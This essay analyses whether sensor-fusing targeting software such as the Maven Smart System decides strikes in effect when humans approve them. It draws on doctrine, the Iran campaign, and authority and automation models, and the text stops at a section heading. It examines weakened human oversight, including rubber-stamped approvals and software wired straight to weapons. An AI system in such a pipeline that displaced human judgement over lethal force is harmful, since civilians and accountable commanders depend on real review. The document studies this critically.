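# Does a sensor-fusing decision-support system make targeting decisions when people authorise the strikes?

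## What is a fused targeting pipeline, and where do people approve?

A fused targeting pipeline is the chain of sensors, software and staff that an armed force uses to get from raw observation to an attack. It relies on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors or databases into one estimate of what things are and where they are. The result is a fused picture, the single display or record that people then work from. The software around that picture is a decision-support system, which gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations for a decision that is formally theirs. A nomination is a proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. An authorisation is formal permission for the attack from someone with the authority to give it. Approvers are the people who give or refuse authorisation, whether an analyst validating a target or a commander ordering the strike.

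Suppose an analyst in a headquarters is looking at a map on a screen. A yellow box labelled "missile launcher" appears around a vehicle. She opens the drone image behind the box, compares it with a radar track, finds nothing wrong and clicks to approve. Some minutes later an aircraft destroys the vehicle. Her superiors can truthfully report that a person checked the target, but the software picked this vehicle out of everything the sensors recorded, labelled it, and supplied both the image and the track she used to check it. Did she decide anything, or did she only approve a result the software had already reached?

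The scene is made up, but the yellow box and the human check are real features of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The meaning of the analyst's click depends on where in the pipeline it came, because people approve several different things before a strike.

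### From collection to strike

The US armed forces divide targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. The joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out the inputs and outputs of each step, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds who does the work in an air headquarters.

In the find step, satellites, drones, aircraft and special forces search areas that intelligence staff chose in advance, following the commander's priorities. When a detection meets the criteria, staff decide what to do with it. They may pursue it at once, pass it to a slower planning process, keep looking, or drop it, in some cases adding it to the no-strike list of things that forces must not attack. In a system such as Maven, computer-vision models (software that recognises objects in images) do a first round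 of this sorting, because they draw boxes around the objects they detect and analysts look at those objects first.

The manual places fusion in the next step, fix. Sensors turn towards the object, and correlating and fusing the data confirms, identifies and locates the target. The step should yield a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed. Tracking then keeps the object under observation. If the sensors lose it, staff have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

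The step confusingly named "target" can be the longest. Operations staff validate the target, check it against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted objects, estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and recommend an option. Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the engagement. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute, lists collateral damage estimates and the ranking of courses of action among the tasks that AI tools now assist with or perform.

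In the engage step, an order goes to an aircrew or firing unit, who must receive and understand it. They keep checking the target's identification during the attack. Afterwards, sensors and analysts assess the result and may recommend a second strike. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven can also work through damage reports and, within minutes, produce new target lists for the next round of targeting.

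According to the manual, the find, fix, track and assess steps rely mostly on intelligence collection, while decision-making is concentrated in the target and engage steps. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate from Merel Ekelhof's research on targeting practice that intelligence staff carry out roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. The people who authorise strikes therefore come in late, and mostly receive somebody else's conclusion about what the object is. This was true long before AI, but software now does more of the early work and delivers results faster. An armed drone can also shorten the chain by finding, identifying and attacking a target from a single platform, and *JP 3-60* says to expect a much shorter approval process when it does.

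### Three things that "approval" can mean

In the narrowest kind of approval, an analyst checks a label the software has assigned. For example, the software marks a shape in an image as a launcher, and the analyst confirms or corrects the label. An analyst can do this well while knowing almost nothing about the war. CSIS reports that analysts remain responsible for checking the labels and that Maven makes the check "quick and straightforward".

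Validating a target requires much more. Staff have to establish that an attack would serve the commander's objectives, that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit it, and that no restriction covers the object. The U.S. Air Force adds that they should confirm the location and consider how the strike would affect other friendly operations. A yellow box shows very little of this. Its label can be correct even when the target is unlawful, since "building" is accurate whether the building holds a barracks or, as at Minab in Iran in February 2026, a school. An error in the label also carries over into validation, because Air Force doctrine requires positive identification for a target to be valid.

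Then a commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the power, orders the attack. That person decides that forces will strike this target, at this time, with this weapon, and accepts the risk. *JP 3-60* places approval of the engagement at the end of the target step and the order itself in the engage step. The President or the Secretary of Defense decides on some sensitive targets, while authority for planned missions normally passes down to the crew. For targets that appear at short notice, the U.S. Air Force recommends giving the authority to whichever command post has the best information. That is sensible, but when the best information is the fused picture, the authority goes to the people viewing it.

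Official assurances rarely make clear which of these they cover. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement that opens *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He was talking about the order to strike. Two years earlier Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the same command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that humans had double-checked its recommendations. That double-checking, as Nadibaidze and colleagues relay it, could have been a look at a label or a full validation. Both officials' statements could be true of a headquarters where one analyst glanced at the image and everyone after her took the identification as given.

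### Years of preparation, or minutes

The time an approver has depends on how the target entered the system. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff have prepared in advance. In peacetime, commands keep databases and folders on the forces and facilities of possible enemies. Analysts break down a system such as an adversary's air defences into components and then into individual sites. Targets that pass vetting and validation go onto a joint target list. For a given period of operations, staff draft a prioritised list from it, which the commander approves, rejects or approves with changes. A single authorisation may therefore cover many nominations, and the person who gives it may never have looked at the evidence for most of them.

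Planning air operations is slow compared with software. According to the U.S. Air Force, most component planning cycles take about 72 to 96 hours, with as many as five daily tasking orders in various stages at once. On the day of the strikes, staff still run planned targets through the kill chain, but only to confirm, change or cancel their earlier decisions.

Dynamic targeting handles targets that come up too late for the plan, including unexpected ones and ones already on a list but not selected for that day. Staff may have to finish the whole process in minutes, so the U.S. Air Force advises them to run the steps at the same time instead of one after another. *JP 3-60* calls for the same general standard of diligence as in deliberate targeting, but accepts that staff may know the target in less detail, provided they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.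 The Air Force acknowledges that a compressed cycle brings more risk because it leaves less time to coordinate.

According to the Air Force, both deliberate and dynamic targeting can involve buildings or vehicles, because staff can plan attacks on most mobile targets and a fixed site can turn up unexpectedly. The two tracks tend to go wrong for different reasons. In dynamic targeting the approver is short of time. Deliberate targeting allows more time, but the record may be out of date, since a site can stay on a list for years after its use has changed.

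### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had far more video than its staff could watch. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had gathered over 4 million hours of footage, Nadibaidze and colleagues report. Satellite imagery is even harder to keep up with. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor. "Maven" now refers to the wider programme, including the models that recognise targets in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform that combines their output with many other feeds.

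Maven's deployment at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project CSIS uses heavily. Industry sources told the think tank that the number has since grown considerably. The feeds include drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents, many in formats that did not work together before. Maven puts them on one map, where yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark zones that forces must not strike, such as civilian infrastructure.

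A user can go from the map to the attack without changing systems. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target, and the software proposes aircraft or other assets that could strike it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

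The full workflow involves more people than the demonstrations suggest. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises. In Probasco's description, the software highlights images for intelligence analysts, then carries the case from them to the decision-makers who choose targets, on to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. General John Cogbill of the same corps gave a shorter summary at a conference in August 2024, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk (2024): ingest the data, run AI on it to identify potential targets, and "digitally pass those targets to a shooter". This is surely shorthand, but it omits any approver from a process whose official description puts human decision at the centre.

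Large language models were added later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles US imagery intelligence, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, draft courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Klare adds that commanders can use them to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and to rank the entries by strategic importance. If so, the models now help rank targets as well as describe the battlefield. The public evidence on these functions is thin. Much of it comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, including a 2023 demonstration that used a notional scenario to show features the company was still planning. Anthropic's Claude supplied the language functions at the start of the Iran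 war. By then, Anthropic had refused, in a dispute with the Pentagon, to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

### How fast, and by whose account

The best-known claim about Maven comes from Probasco, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff behind it and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. But the claim compares exercises with a war. Probasco based it on interviews with unnamed corps members, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on her team's observation of one development exercise in June 2023. The claim is about output per person, and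 she gives no figure for how many of the nominations were correct. Later accounts, including the one in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, say that 20 people did what 2,000 did and leave out that the 20 were working in exercises.

Probasco also reports that army leaders responded to this success by setting a goal of 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This calculation only gives a sense of scale, because the army set the goal for its firing units, not for one cell.

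Other figures for the system's speed and use have weaker support. An unnamed official at the imagery agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS estimates that there are now roughly 80,000 by applying that rate to a reported 20,000 in May 2025. The system has certainly spread, since every US combatant command held licences by early 2026.

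The United States opened its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. A White House count of 8 April, which Klare cites, gives more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits CSIS's separate estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled, which Pigman (2026) reported for the news agency AFP in *AI at war*. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military target, but the New York Times and other outlets reported destroyed civilian facilities.

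The tempo is therefore fairly well established, but Maven's contribution to it is much less clear. Officials have described in general terms what the system does, Stanley at Palantir's own conference and Cooper in a video briefing. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment when AFP asked how it had performed in Iran. The analysts at RUSI think AI tools were almost certainly used in the campaign, but say the degree of human oversight remains unclear.

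The number of strikes does not fill that gap. Many of the first day's targets probably came from deliberate lists, which staff could have validated weeks or years earlier, without time pressure. A thousand strikes in a day is equally compatible with a thousand careful reviews and with a commander signing off a long list whose entries nobody had rechecked. Distinguishing between the two would require a record of who looked at which targets, and for how long.

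### Comparable systems elsewhere

Several other countries use or are testing decision-support systems. NATO allies use Maven. Ukraine's defence ministry built Delta, a platform for battlefield maps and planning, with NATO partners, and by one report 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use Kropyva, an application that sends a target's coordinates to the nearest artillery battery. Israel has used the systems Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Russian state media describe an automated command system called Acacia-M, but little is known about its actual use, and China is experimenting with decision support at several levels of command. These systems differ a good deal, and some may contain little AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose review covers the Ukrainian, Russian and Israeli cases up to September 2024, note that some experts regard the Ukrainian artillery tools as traditional software.

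### Decision support and autonomous weapons

These decision-support systems produce information. They need not be connected to a weapon, and their output destroys nothing until a person acts on it. They are therefore not autonomous weapon systems in the usual sense, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Diplomats and lawyers have spent years discussing autonomous weapons, particularly in a United Nations expert group in Geneva. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus has drawn attention away from software used earlier in the targeting process that may matter more.

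"Support" covers a wide range of functions. The same review sorts these systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict, and those that prescribe a course of action. Maven's map is descriptive, and its ranked list of strike assets is prescriptive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define military decision-support systems by six functions: taking in data, generating insights for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing what the system holds, and connecting to existing systems. Because the automated steps come after the decision, software may both prepare the choice and carry it out, with a short human step in between.

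That interval keeps such a pipeline out of the other category, and removing it may take no new technology. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military fielded in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switched that mode on. With the mode off, a person had to act before the system fired. The distinction depends on whether a person acts between the selection of a target and the use of force against it, however little that act contributes. An approver who accepts every nomination unread therefore meets that condition as fully as one who investigates each.

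## What would it mean for the system to make the decision?

Officials and critics can agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about who decided on it. Suppose an approver accepts a nominated target after ten seconds' review, and an aircraft destroys it. A defence minister can point out that the strike would not have happened without the approver's click. A critic can reply that the approver was always going to click. Both may be right, because the minister means who had the right to say no and the critic means what settled the matter in practice. Some scholars of targeting accept neither description because they doubt that any single person or program makes the decision.

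### A person decides

Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, made the company's case in a BBC interview during the Iran war, republished by MyJoyOnline. "There is always a human that makes the ultimate decision", he said, and he called Maven a "support tool" that pulls together information staff once had to go through item by item. The Pentagon takes the same position. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee in the spring of 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, called Maven a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

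The best argument that people make the decision starts from the fact that a system's nomination has no force until someone with delegated authority turns it into an order, which that person may refuse to do. If the strike turns out to be wrong, investigators can ask the officer for her reasons and her superiors can punish her, but it makes no sense to question or punish a program. If armed forces accepted that software makes decisions, every commander would also have an excuse when a strike went wrong.

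Vice President JD Vance told graduates of the US Air Force Academy on 28 May 2026 that decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines", according to Military Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (2026). He asked them to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers. The longer extracts in LBC's *Life and death decisions must be made by humans not machines* include his advice to use technology "but never submit to it". Unlike Hegseth, who was describing how things are, Vance was giving an instruction. Urging officers to guard their role implies that they can lose it, so an officer could keep her title and her approval button and still give up the decision.

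Mosley's assurance covers only the existence of a human step and leaves what happens in that step to the armed forces. When the BBC asked what would happen if commanders short of time told their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output, he said that was "really a question for our military customers". He also described the human in the loop as "the current set-up". Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that his colleague Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg TV that people would remember the Iran war as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology. That describes a larger role than a support tool's. But I would give his remark little weight, because executives use television interviews to promote their products, and AI could drive the pace of a campaign without choosing its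 targets.

### The system decides in effect

At a hearing on military AI held by the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, addressed the approval button itself, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA spoke about the compressed kill chain.

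This second answer rests on prediction. Suppose approval follows nearly every nomination, and would have followed a different nomination just as readily. Then anyone who knows the software's output can predict what the force will attack, and learning who the approver is adds nothing. Her step takes time but doesn't change the outcome. Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, has warned of the human acting as a "spectator" or "rubber stamp" in decisions that end someone's life.

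The hearing offers little evidence of how often people approve targets without meaningful review. Its notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or a software company. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, describes safeguards that exist only in name once there are more targets than any operator can review. Batt (2026), a lawyer at an advocacy group, goes furthest in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, writing that US forces were "mass-approving" AI-generated targets in Iran without meaningful review. She relies on the speed of the Iran campaign and on reports from Gaza that approvers spent seconds on a target, sometimes only to confirm that it was a man.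 Her claim about Iran may be true, but it goes beyond the public evidence, because the pace of strikes cannot show how carefully staff reviewed the targets. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, more cautiously told the BBC that putting speed and scale first leaves "very little time for meaningful verification".

### Many people and tools decide together

Merel Ekelhof, the legal scholar behind the estimate that intelligence staff do most of the work of targeting, gives the third answer. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that debates about human control wrongly focus on the moment when someone releases a weapon, because in practice control is spread across an organisation and over time. A pilot who drops a bomb through cloud onto coordinates she received that morning may know almost nothing about the building below. Most of the human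 control over the strike was exercised by the analysts who identified the building, the lawyers who looked at the restrictions, the specialists who chose the weapon and the commander who picked the day.

Software fits easily into this account as one more contributor. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, says that humans and AI should be studied together as one socio-technical system, along with the doctrine and politics around them. She also warns, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, that a person's presence does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, goes further, arguing that the influences of people and machines become impossible to separate, so it is misleading to picture a human judging independently and then "controlling"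 a machine.

Of the three accounts, this one seems to me the most accurate description of a headquarters. It also makes it easiest for people to avoid responsibility, because if thirty people and six programs each decided a little, it is hard to say who should have stopped a bad strike. Counting the participants also doesn't show how much each of them contributed. If all thirty people rely on one label from the software, the software made the only identification.

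### Klonowska's line between making and supporting

At a panel during a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, Klonowska also proposed a way to distinguish systems that make decisions from systems that support them. Woodcock (2023) summarises the panel in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. Klonowska counts a system as decision-making if it can connect its data processing with the use of force, as software inside a weapon can, whether or not there is a human in the loop. A decision-support system is part of the targeting cycle but needs a human to turn its output into action.

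Drawing the line at a connection to a weapon is attractive because an engineer can check for the connection without guessing what an approver was thinking. It also identifies a real danger, because once the connection exists, a change of settings may be enough to remove the person.

Palantir's software shows how hard it can be to draw a line between supporting a targeting decision and making it. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan's report for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with the company in May 2026. It says the platform behind Maven can run so that a human approves a target and the system then completes the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military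 data network, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to however far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law.

The system counts as decision-making if classified by its capacity, but as decision support if classified by its need for a human before anything fires. Connecting a data link to a weapon would move the same software from the second category to the first, even if every analyst and commander in the headquarters worked as before. The distinction therefore has to apply to a particular installation, and even then it concerns what happens after the system produces its output. Whether the approver decided anything depends mostly on what happened before she answered. For example, a commander can sign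 a printed target list unread, even though the list has no connection to any weapon.

This would probably not surprise Klonowska. At the same panel, she objected to treating control as either present or absent, and pointed out that a user with one hour interacts with a system very differently from a user with five.

Joseph Chapa, a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston, made a similar point at the Lantos hearing when he said that the debate should not focus solely on autonomy. In The Cipher Brief's definitions, a system with a human "in the loop" uses force only with human authorisation. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself, but a supervisor can override it. With the human "out of the loop", there is neither authorisation nor supervision. A person who approves strikes is "in the loop" whether approval takes ten seconds or five hours, so these terms do not distinguish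 the two cases that matter most here. Chapa's "solely" is still a better position than dropping autonomy from the debate, as some critics would, because even excellent evidence is no use to an approver if the system does not wait for her answer.

### Formal and real authority

A similar problem arises in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. A subordinate may have real authority over a decision that is formally the boss's, simply because the subordinate knows more.

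Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent who works for her. They face a set of possible projects that look alike from the outside, at least one of them so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts because she has nothing better to go on. If neither finds out, they do nothing. The agent therefore has real authority in a share of cases equal to

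(1 − E) × e.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the approver would be the principal and the software the agent. If she learns enough by her own efforts to judge one nomination in twenty, E is 0.05, and if the software always has something to propose, e is 1. The software then has real authority in 95 per cent of cases, although the approver keeps all her formal authority. These numbers are invented, but overload and urgency are among the things that shift real authority towards a subordinate in the model, and a targeting cell in the middle of an air campaign is likely to have a lot of both.

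In the model, the approver accepts the recommendation because that is sensible given what she knows. How well this works out for her depends on how often the option the agent prefers is also good for her, which in targeting means how often the nominations are right. Approving excellent nominations without scrutiny could therefore do less harm than thinking carefully about poor ones.

The comparison with Aghion and Tirole's agent is limited because his wishes shape what he recommends, and a model that detects launchers in images has no wishes of that kind. People chose its training images, its list of object types and its threshold for drawing a box, so some of what looks like the software's real authority may belong to them.

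### Which stage the machine does

We can also ask which part of the work the machine has taken over. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied automation in fields such as aviation, proposed four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. These stages are similar to the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for combat.

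A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" uses a ten-level scale for choosing and acting. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 10 it decides and acts on its own, ignoring the human.

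Maven, as the Pentagon has shown it publicly, scores high on the first two stages because it gathers the feeds and labels the objects. It also ranks the aircraft that could strike a target, which puts it near level 3 on the choice of weapon. Palantir's example with the soldier and the tablet looks like level 5. When Hegseth says that humans make decisions, he presumably means that they select the action, which would still be true if machines did all the acquiring and analysing.

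Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales who sat on the same panel as Klonowska, argued that it matters a good deal which stage is automated. If a system detects objects in satellite images, its output passes to people who can catch errors, while a system that selects actions leaves people much less chance to catch them. I think this is only partly right, because people further down the chain can catch an error only if they have some way to detect it. Suppose a model labels a water tanker as a launcher. The lawyer checks whether the force may attack launchers, the weapons specialist works out what will destroy a launcher, and the commander decides that destroying launchers is worth the risk. All three do their jobs properly, and the force still bombs a water tanker. Here the automated analysis has determined the outcome as much as an outright recommendation would have.

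### Three tests

These ideas suggest three questions to ask about any strike.

1. Would the outcome have changed if the system's output had been different?
2. Would it have changed if the approver's judgement had been different?
3. Could the approver have known enough to refuse?

The first two questions don't settle the argument, because the answer to both is yes in any pipeline where targets come from the system and a person holds a veto. The force strikes only if the system nominates a target and the approver accepts it, so both steps are necessary. The minister and the critic each rely on one of these facts.

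The approver's answer, A, depends on the system's nomination, N, and on whatever else she knows, K. If K includes facts about the target that didn't come from the system, she may have a good reason to reject a nomination, so A can be 0 when N is 1. If K is empty, A can depend only on N. An approver who trusts the system will then accept whatever it nominates, so N determines whether the strike happens.

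The system arguably makes the decision in effect when a different output would have changed the outcome and the approver could not have known enough to refuse the strike. A person makes the decision when she could have formed her own judgement and that judgement could have changed the outcome. They share the decision when the output affected the outcome and she could also have corrected it.

Whether the officer "could have known" depends on the time and access she had. Davison's list of what a user needs is a good guide: time to deliberate, the information that the legal judgement calls for, and enough understanding of the system's limits to challenge it. If she could have opened the evidence with one click and had ten minutes to spare, she could have known, and she is responsible for not looking. If her commander had told her to clear the queue by noon, this is much less certain. Knowing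 is also not enough if she cannot safely act on what she knows, for instance because officers who refuse nominations lose their posts.

A "yes" to the first question doesn't show that the system made the decision, because something can make a difference without deciding. A different weather forecast can cancel an air raid, but the forecaster doesn't make that decision. A "no" can also be misleading. Suppose software flags a radar station that was already on a target list. The force would have struck the station without the software, but in this case the software's nomination led to the attack. Philosophers of causation call this preemption, where one cause produces a result that a backup would otherwise have produced. Such cases are one reason to ask these questions about a few hundred nominations together and not only about one.

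### Four invented pipelines

The questions are easier to judge on cases. None of these four exists, though parts of them resemble real systems.

In the first case, a brigade's software merges radar tracks and drone positions on a map and labels nothing. An officer notices a column of vehicles and asks a forward observer what they are, then she and her staff build the argument for an attack.

In the second case, a model picks one truck out of several thousand and labels it a launcher. An analyst has twenty minutes and the full video, and can send another drone.

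In the third case, software scores and ranks 300 buildings by how likely they are to be command posts. The approver has twenty seconds for each building, or an hour and forty minutes for the whole list. For each one, she sees an address, a score and one of the images the software used.

In the fourth, a soldier watching a road gets a proposal on his tablet to strike the armoured vehicle in front of him. If he taps "approve", the software sends the coordinates to an armed drone, which attacks without any further human step.

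| Pipeline | Would a different output have changed the outcome? | Would a different judgement by the approver? | Could the approver have known enough to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map display | Perhaps not; the observer might have reported the column anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled truck | Yes; nobody would have looked at this truck | Yes | Yes, if the second drone arrives in time |
| Ranked list | Yes | Yes, formally | Rarely |
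| Soldier's tablet | Yes | Yes | Yes for what he can see, no for the rest |

The middle column is nearly the same for every pipeline. An official can therefore say that a human made the decision in each one, but we learn little from that about how the pipelines differ.

The software in effect makes the targeting decisions when people approve strikes from the ranked list. Suppose building 212 was a command post until last year, when a clinic moved in. The approver would need to know about the clinic to refuse the strike for the right reason, and she can't learn about it from her screen. She could refuse every tenth building to show independence, which would change what the force destroys, but her refusals would have nothing to do with what is in the buildings.

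The soldier with the tablet decides more than the approver of the ranked list does, because he can see the vehicle and whether children are standing next to it. This is surprising because, by Klonowska's criterion, the tablet is the case among the four where the machine decides most, since the software's output leads directly to force. The soldier still can't see whether the vehicle belongs to a unit that surrendered an hour ago. If he were in a bunker with a cropped image instead of a view of the road, he would be in the same position as the approver.

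In the case of the labelled truck, too, the analyst would no longer be making the decision if the second drone were taken away and the twenty minutes cut to twenty seconds, even if the software stayed the same. Something similar may have happened in Gaza. According to Nadibaidze, Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems might have been meant as databases for analysts but appear to have been used in practice to validate targets.

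The design of the screen also matters, though less than time and evidence. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies military human-machine teams at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compared a system that presents its most probable answer with one that sets out the advantages and drawbacks of several. He thought the second helps users stay critical and overcome the machine's mistakes, but that an explanation is no help if it is too long to read in the time available. The approver with twenty seconds would probably not read a list of drawbacks for each building.

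### Commanders have always relied on a staff

A serious objection to this is that relying on software cannot take the decision away from a commander. Commanders have always worked from a picture of the battlefield that other people made, and have usually approved what their staff recommended. If relying on somebody else's picture meant that somebody else decided, then hardly any commander in a modern war would have decided anything, which most people would find absurd.

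One response is that AI does something earlier tools did not. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that, apart from automated air defences, earlier technologies only affected the input to a human decision, while AI "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. But staff officers also reach verdicts routinely, and recommending an option is a large part of their job. A good reply therefore has to show how the software differs from a staff officer, as well as from a tool like a radar set.

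The most obvious difference is that a commander can question people. She can ask an analyst how he knows, what he left out and what would change his mind, and she may learn something from his expression before he answers. Van Diggelen said that users who cannot explain how a software system reached its output may end up following it blindly. Language models can answer questions too, but if a separate vision model labelled the truck, the language model's answer is new text about that label and may not match how the vision model arrived at it. A bigger problem with this distinction is that it matters only when the commander has time to ask. If she approves 300 targets in a morning, she will not question her human analysts about them either.

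Staff also have duties. An analyst who passes on an identification he doubts knows he can face discipline, which gives him a reason to speak up that software lacks. As Davison points out, an algorithm supplies only a "technical proxy" for a legal judgement. A program can detect the shape of a tank, but it has no obligation to ask whether attacking this tank now is lawful. However, Maven has not abolished the analysts. Those who remain have the same duties as before, though the amount they can do to fulfil them has changed. Mosley places responsibility for using the output with the military, and the military places it with the commander, who has the least chance to check it. Her duty may be heavier than before, since she has fewer people to share it with.

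The reply I find hardest to answer is that people do not all make the same mistakes. If a tired analyst mistakes water tankers for launchers, her colleague on the next shift may well notice. A model with the same fault makes the mistake in every headquarters that uses it, on every tanker that looks similar, until someone notices. But analysts who trained at the same school and work from the same out-of-date database can all be wrong together, and a forceful commander can make their judgments even more alike. Staff have an advantage over a model only if they see different evidence and are free to disagree, which they cannot do if they all spend their shifts confirming the same yellow boxes. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whom Nadibaidze quotes, worries less about machines replacing people than about making human decision-making "too robotic".

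None of these replies fully answers the objection. They show that a staff can give a commander something that software does not, if she has time to ask and they are free to answer. The objection is right that rubber-stamping is older than AI, but a commander who signed whatever her staff put in front of her in 1991 did not do much deciding either.

Even so, the two cases differ in who receives the authority the commander gives up. When the commander of 1991 signed without reading, her real authority went to officers down the corridor who had looked at this particular target, and an investigator could later find them and ask what they saw. With software, part of that authority goes to whoever chose the training images and set the threshold for a yellow box. They may have done so a year earlier, in another country, without this building in mind.

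## What has the software settled before anyone is asked to approve?

Whoever sets the threshold for a yellow box decides which shapes are brought to an analyst's attention. That threshold is one of many choices made between the sensor and the approval button. Engineers usually sort these choices with a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence committee that oversaw military research in the 1980s and 1990s. Staff on one of the US Army's main intelligence systems used the model's levels to explain their work, according to Defense One's *Harnessing the full power of sensor fusion* (2009).

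The levels differ in what the software estimates. The definitions below broadly follow *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, and the examples are invented.

| Level | What the software estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | A patch of bright pixels, a burst of radio |
| 1 | Single objects | A heavy vehicle at this spot, probably a launcher |
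| 2 | Relations between objects | The vehicle is part of a convoy |
| 3 | Consequences and threats | The convoy may fire on a friendly base |
| 4 | The system's own performance | Coverage of the road is poor, so a drone should move |

The JDL model is a way of sorting problems, and products don't have to follow its structure. In *Evolution of the JDL Model* (2023), a history published by the International Society of Information Fusion, the model's developers admit "We made it up" and warn that the numbering of its levels does not set an order. Machine learning can go directly from raw measurements to a claim about a whole situation, and then nobody can inspect the steps in between because the software never produced them.

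### How three reports become one launcher

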